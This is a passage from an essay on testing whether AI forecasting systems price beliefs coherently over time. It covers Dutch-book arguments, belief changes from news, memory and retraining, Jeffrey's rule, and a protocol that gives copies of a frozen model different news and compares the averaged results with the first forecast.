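Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a system by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises but can't bid more than its wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. All the hypotheses also receive a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has gone broke can eventually bid again.

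If the system can efficiently find an option in each round that guarantees a minimum reward, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those minimums. A system that can always refuse to bet therefore can't keep losing to Dutch books on average, though it may lose to many of them while it is learning.

The theory also covers choices whose value depends on the system itself. Suppose one box contains 50 cents, and another contains a dollar if the system's program chooses the first box and is empty otherwise. No system could know the contents of both boxes and always take the larger sum. If it was going to take the 50 cents, the other box would contain a dollar, so it would take that box instead, but then that box would be empty. A system that satisfies Oesterheld and colleagues' requirements learns to take the 50 cents almost every time, because the other box is empty whenever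 the system chooses it.

These requirements don't make the system's probabilities coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could do so. Like logical induction, their theory describes only long-run behaviour, and the system need not start by treating the digits of π as 50–50. They argue that no theory could tell people what odds to offer their colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture.

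## Systems whose beliefs change continuously

A bettor can exploit a contradiction between two prices only if both are open to bets at the same time. An agent that keeps reading the news may quote the two prices hours apart and change its beliefs in between. A tester who treats the prices as simultaneous can then mistake learning for incoherence.

### Seven cents in hindsight

Suppose a tester asks an agent to price A, the claim that a bill will pass this year, and the agent answers $0.55. News then arrives, and the agent prices not-A at $0.52. The prices add up to $1.07, so if the tester had sold the agent a ticket on each claim at those prices, with each ticket paying $1 if its claim is true, the tester would have kept 7 cents whether or not the bill passed.

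But the bettor would have had to sell the first ticket before the news, which lowered the agent's price for A from 0.55 to 0.48. If the agent is coherent, it must have assigned some probability beforehand to a rise as well, for example equal chances of 0.48 and 0.62.

| News | New price of A | Price of not-A | Bettor's profit from selling both tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for the bill | 0.48 | 0.52 | +$0.07 |
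| Good for the bill | 0.62 | 0.38 | −$0.07 |

After good news, the bettor could decide not to sell the second ticket, but it would already have sold one ticket for 55 cents, and the agent now values that ticket at 62 cents. No plan made before the news guarantees a profit.

A tester who picks the trades after seeing both prices can always make a profit equal to the price change, so an agent that learns more between questions will look worse. On the logarithmic measure that Paleka and colleagues use, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough to make a perfectly coherent system fail the negation check.

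The simplest remedy is to ask for the price of A again, in a fresh context so that the system can't repeat its earlier answer. If the system now says 0.48, its first price was out of date, but if it still says 0.55, the contradiction is real. The tester can also reverse the order of the questions. A system that prices both A and not-A at 0.6 gives a total of 1.2 in either order. If a system's price for A rises by 0.05 between the questions, the total is 0.95 when A comes first and 1.05 when not-A comes first.

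The bettor can sometimes collect the 7 cents. If the agent publishes its forecasts and leaves 0.55 on its website after posting 0.52, the bettor can bet at both prices, no matter when the agent worked them out.

### Offers and questions that change the price

The test can also change the price. Suppose a system prices A at 0.5 and thinks that half of all bettors know the truth, while the other half choose a side by tossing a coin. A bettor then has a 75% chance of asking to buy a ticket on A if A is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. The system should therefore charge a buyer 75 cents and, by the same reasoning, pay a seller only 25. A tester expecting a single price would see a 50-cent gap, though the system has responded correctly to each request.

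Language models treat other people's prices as evidence. In the forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the prompt includes market prices, and most models' forecasts stay close to them, though they tend to be lower than the market's when its price implies near certainty. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent found a high price for "yes" on the prediction market Polymarket, explicitly used it, and raised its probability to 0.94 and then 0.95. The agent would have been wrong to follow that price if it had come from a bettor who knew nothing.

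The tester can avoid this by collecting every price before offering any bets, then choosing the trades with a fixed formula. Trades that depend only on the system's own prices contain no information about the bill. If the system will see the trades, the tester should explain this in the prompt, though the system may not believe it.

Earlier questions and answers can influence a model even if they contain no bets. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task, and then asked again in the same context. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. Others read long political texts or researched political topics on the web. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

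| Model | After a debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

These are changes of opinion, mostly about values, and a good argument may justify them. Some may be random, since a model with a 90% chance of answering "support" each time would switch 18% of the time. But the changes after debates are too large to ignore, and they suggest that a tester shouldn't put a long argument about one question in the same context as the next question.

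A model's stated position and its behavior can also diverge. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases, but its choice of tools, from which the researchers inferred a position, changed in 9.9%. Akke and colleagues found a related effect in their chemistry experiments. The models kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in their context, and explored more widely when the researchers removed that history.

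### Memory, search and retraining

Starting a new context doesn't help if the product has a memory. Many assistants store notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant, so an assistant asked about not-A may retrieve its answer about A, or an unrelated remark by the user. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for belief changes over long interactions, tests models with and without such retrieval. One part checks whether a model can tell new evidence from mere pressure in the conversation. The paper notes that retrieval improves recall of facts, but its effect on how models keep track of beliefs is less well understood.

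Live search changes an agent's prices within a single forecast. The agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* recorded a probability at intervals during their research. In one case, the agent discovered that the question counted only events after the market's creation and saw a market price favouring "no". Its probability fell to 0.58, then 0.47, and finally 0.45. Suppose a tester had recorded the event's price at 0.58 and the negation's price at the end. A coherent agent would have priced the negation at 0.55, so the two prices would have totalled 1.13 instead of 1. The agent's understanding of the question had also changed, so the prices were for slightly different claims.

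On average, the agents' last recorded probabilities were better forecasts than their first, so a tester who stopped the research early to keep prices stable would test worse forecasts. The last recorded probability could also differ from the forecast the agent submitted. The tester should use the submitted forecast if people will rely on that one.

Retraining is harder to deal with because it can change both the prices and the way the system responds to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared ordinary models with three small models from the same families that had received extra training in reasoning. The reasoning models consistently revised their forecasts more like human forecasters, particularly in the two larger pairs. If a developer replaced one kind with the other between two questions, the earlier model's behaviour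 would give the bettor a poor guide to the new model's.

A tester therefore has to decide who is responsible for both prices. Goldstein's distinction between the agent of the model and the agent of the context leaves out the product, which may combine several models with a search engine and a memory. Suppose a product sends the question about A to a large model, which gives a probability of 0.55, and the question about not-A to a cheaper one, which gives 0.52. Each model may be coherent, but if the company offers to trade $1 bets at both prices, a trader can sell it both for $1.07, and it will lose 7 cents whether or not A is true. The company is responsible for that loss even though the prices came from two models.

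The choice should depend on the purpose of the test. A customer who relies on a company's published forecasts should test the product, including its outdated prices. A researcher who wants to know how one model reasons should fix its parameters and ask both questions in separate, otherwise identical contexts.

### Learning without a statable piece of evidence

Even with a fixed model, it may be impossible to say what it learned. Conditioning requires a claim E that the system has become certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought this requirement was too strict, because experience often makes us more confident of something without making us certain of it.

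In the earlier barometer example, the system gave a 50% chance that the barometer would fall, an 80% chance of rain if it did, and a 20% chance if it didn't. Suppose the system sees only a blurred photograph of the barometer and becomes 90% sure that it has fallen. It can't condition on the fall, because it isn't certain of it. Jeffrey's rule is to average the old conditional probabilities, using the new probabilities of the evidence as weights:

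P₁(A) = Σ P₀(A | Eᵢ) × P₁(Eᵢ), adding over every possibility Eᵢ.

The new price for rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the system were certain of the fall, the rule would give 0.8, the same as conditioning.

The rule assumes that the photograph affects the probability of rain only through the barometer. If the photograph also shows dark clouds, the system should change its probability of rain given a fall as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brad Armendt showed that a bettor can guarantee a profit from someone who plans to break Jeffrey's rule. As with conditioning, the argument doesn't apply to someone who drops her old conditional probabilities without having planned to. Jeffrey didn't regard the rule as compulsory.

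Following Jeffrey's rule isn't enough to avoid a guaranteed loss either, as *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) points out. Suppose the system knows that any photograph will make it either 60% or 90% sure of a fall. By the rule, its price for a ticket on rain will then be 56 or 74 cents. Its price today is 50 cents, so the bettor can buy a ticket now and sell it back tomorrow for at least 56.

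For a language model, the exact text it received can often replace uncertain evidence. The software records every character of a news report, and the model can be certain that it received the report while doubting that the report is true. But this doesn't cover a price that changes because the model spent longer reasoning. Abram Demski, whose adversary with a supply of proofs appeared in the previous section, defends Jeffrey's approach mainly because thinking longer can improve an opinion without any new observation, and the thinker can't know the result in advance.

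### Which constraints survive

Jeffrey's general view, which he called *radical probabilism*, allows a rational person to change her probabilities without tracing each change to something she has become certain of. Skyrms shows that her changes are still constrained, starting with an example about ordinary goods. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the proceeds and keep a dollar. Tomorrow the apples will be worth at least $2, more than enough to buy the orange, so the trader profits without knowing how likely each apple price is.

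By the same reasoning, today's list of ticket prices must be a weighted average of the lists the system might quote tomorrow, with the same weights for every ticket. Each ticket's price today must therefore be between its lowest and highest possible prices tomorrow. For the bill, 0.55 is between 0.48 and 0.62, so there is no Dutch book. If the only possible later prices were 0.48 and 0.52, the bettor could sell a ticket for 55 cents and buy it back for no more than 52.

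Comparing whole lists of prices is much more informative. In the evening, the system in the barometer example that didn't raise its price enough quoted 0.5 for a fall and 0.5 for rain. In the morning, it would quote 1 for a fall and 0.6 for rain if the barometer had fallen, or 0 and 0.2 if it hadn't. Its evening price for rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, so it passes the check on the rain ticket alone. But only equal weights give the right average for the barometer ticket, and those weights give 0.4 for rain, not the 0.5 it quoted. This comparison reveals the same fault that the Lewis–Teller strategy does, but nobody has to quote a conditional price.

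For a system that also prices tickets on its own later prices, Skyrms derives Reflection and the martingale property from the same requirement. These tickets settle as soon as the later price appears, even if nobody ever settles the claim itself. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) also supports both principles with an argument from the value of information and cites an existing argument from expected accuracy, neither of which depends on a bettor.

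| Constraint | Does it hold without conditioning? | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prices are coherent at each time | Yes | The prices at that time |
| Today's list is an average of the possible later lists | Yes | Every list the system might quote later |
| Today's price equals the expected later price | Yes | The possible later prices and the system's probabilities for them |
| The later price equals the earlier conditional price | Only if the system has committed to a rule for responding to a known set of possibilities | The rule and the possibilities |

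The requirements about later prices, like Reflection, apply only to changes the system regards as learning. A system need not trust a retrained successor, just as the man who took LSQ shouldn't trust his later confidence that he can fly.

Conditioning also isn't enough for sensible long-run behaviour. Demski describes a system that considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one-third of the time or two-thirds of the time, and starts with equal confidence in each. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will repeatedly become equal. Each time, the system returns to 0.5 for each hypothesis, and the next toss moves it to one-third for one and two-thirds for the other. Its beliefs will swing like this for ever, even though it conditions perfectly. A bettor has no guaranteed profit by the system's own probabilities, because the system is certain that the coin isn't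 fair. But someone who knew the coin was fair could keep buying bets on a hypothesis at one-third and selling them at two-thirds.

### Giving each copy different news

A tester can't see all the prices a person might have quoted, because the person hears only one version of the news. With software, she can make copies and give each a different version. A feasible test of the bill forecast would have five steps:

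1. Freeze the model's parameters and settings, along with its instructions, its memory and the pages its search tool can return.
2. List the possible pieces of news so that exactly one must arrive, including the possibility that nothing does.
3. Make several copies of the starting context. Ask some for the price of A and others for the probability of each piece of news.
4. Give each remaining copy one piece of news and ask for the price of A. Repeat this enough times to average out random variation.
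5. Multiply each later price by the system's own probability for that news, add the results and compare the total with the first price.

Suppose a committee is due to report on the bill this week but may postpone its decision.

| News | System's probability | Coherent system's later price | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee supports the bill | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Committee opposes the bill | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
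| No report this week | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.55 |

The total matches the first price of 0.55. If the copy given no news had left its price at 0.55, the total would have been 0.625. The bettor could then have guaranteed a profit of 7.5 cents, provided the system behaved as its copies did, by buying a ticket on the bill today, selling it back later and using bets on the committee to even out the results. The test differs from Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check because each copy is told the news as something that has happened, rather than asked to suppose it.

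Leaving out the possibility of a week without a report would make the coherent system look wrong, because the other two possibilities would then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the average would be 0.70. Using the tester's probabilities instead of the system's would also distort the average. If she thought the committee had a 50% chance of supporting the bill and a 40% chance of postponing, she would get 0.595.

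The pieces of news must not overlap. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have a one-in-three chance of winning an election. One copy learns that the winner is Ann or Bob, and another learns that it is Bob or Carol. If each simply conditions on what it has learned, Bob's price rises to 0.5 in both, so no weighted average of the two prices equals the original one-third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general point to Dmitri Gallow. The tester can fix the problem by saying how the message is chosen, for example that if Bob has won, an official tosses a coin to decide which of the two messages to send. A copy that takes this into account leaves Bob's price at one-third.

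The copies should also receive reports of similar length and style, in the same order. Geng and colleagues found that longer reading often changed models' positions more, so if one copy read a long favourable report and another a short unfavourable one, the effects of length and content would be mixed. Order can matter even under Jeffrey's rule. In the barometer example, setting the probability of a fall to 0.6 and then that of rain to 0.6 leaves a fall at 0.62 and rain at 0.60. Reversing the steps leaves a fall at 0.60 and rain at 0.62. Giving one copy irrelevant text would also help, since He and colleagues found that models' estimates can drift predictably while they reason without new evidence.

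Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment close to this protocol. They asked each model for a forecast with and without a dated news item, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news from Metaculus. The models often changed their forecasts in the same direction as the site's human forecasters, but not by enough. Each model saw only news that had really appeared, so the experiment can't show whether its forecasts across all the news that might have appeared would average to its first forecast.

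It is also weaker evidence of underreaction than it seems. The humans' change reflected everything that had happened between the question's opening and the news item, while the model received only one snippet, so a model that responded perfectly to the snippet could still move less than the humans. The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of two or three percentage points.

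### What the copies leave out

Two copies of a software system can start in exactly the same state, so any difference between their answers beyond random variation comes from what the tester gave them. A psychologist could give different news to two groups of people, but their members would start with different opinions, and she couldn't make them forget a question before asking it again. An outside tester can use copies properly only if the developer lets her control the model version, memory and sources. If any of these changes without her knowledge, later copies may answer differently from earlier ones.

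Later prices can be wrong even when their average matches, because overreactions to different news can cancel out, as they did for the rain forecaster who violated Reflection. The tester can catch these overreactions by asking beforehand for the price of A conditional on each possible piece of news, then comparing those prices with the later ones.

Freezing the search tool also prevents the agent from deciding what to look for, as it normally would. A report that supports the bill may lead the agent to different pages than a report that opposes it. The tester could prepare separate search results for each copy, but she would have to invent most of them, and the model might notice. She also can't prepare results for news that nobody has anticipated.

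A developer could in principle test the effects of retraining by copying a model's parameters and training each copy on different documents. This would take far more compute than changing a prompt, and the training itself might make a copy's forecasts worse.

When copying is impossible, the tester has to rely on the changes that actually occur. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to test a series of forecasts for the same quantity using only the revisions. For example, if the first forecast gives inflation a 30% chance of being below 2%, later forecasts should also give it a 30% chance on average. The tester needs many such series, because the same news can easily move all the later forecasts in one series in the same direction. As with the Martingale Score, a failure could mean that the system was badly calibrated rather than incoherent.
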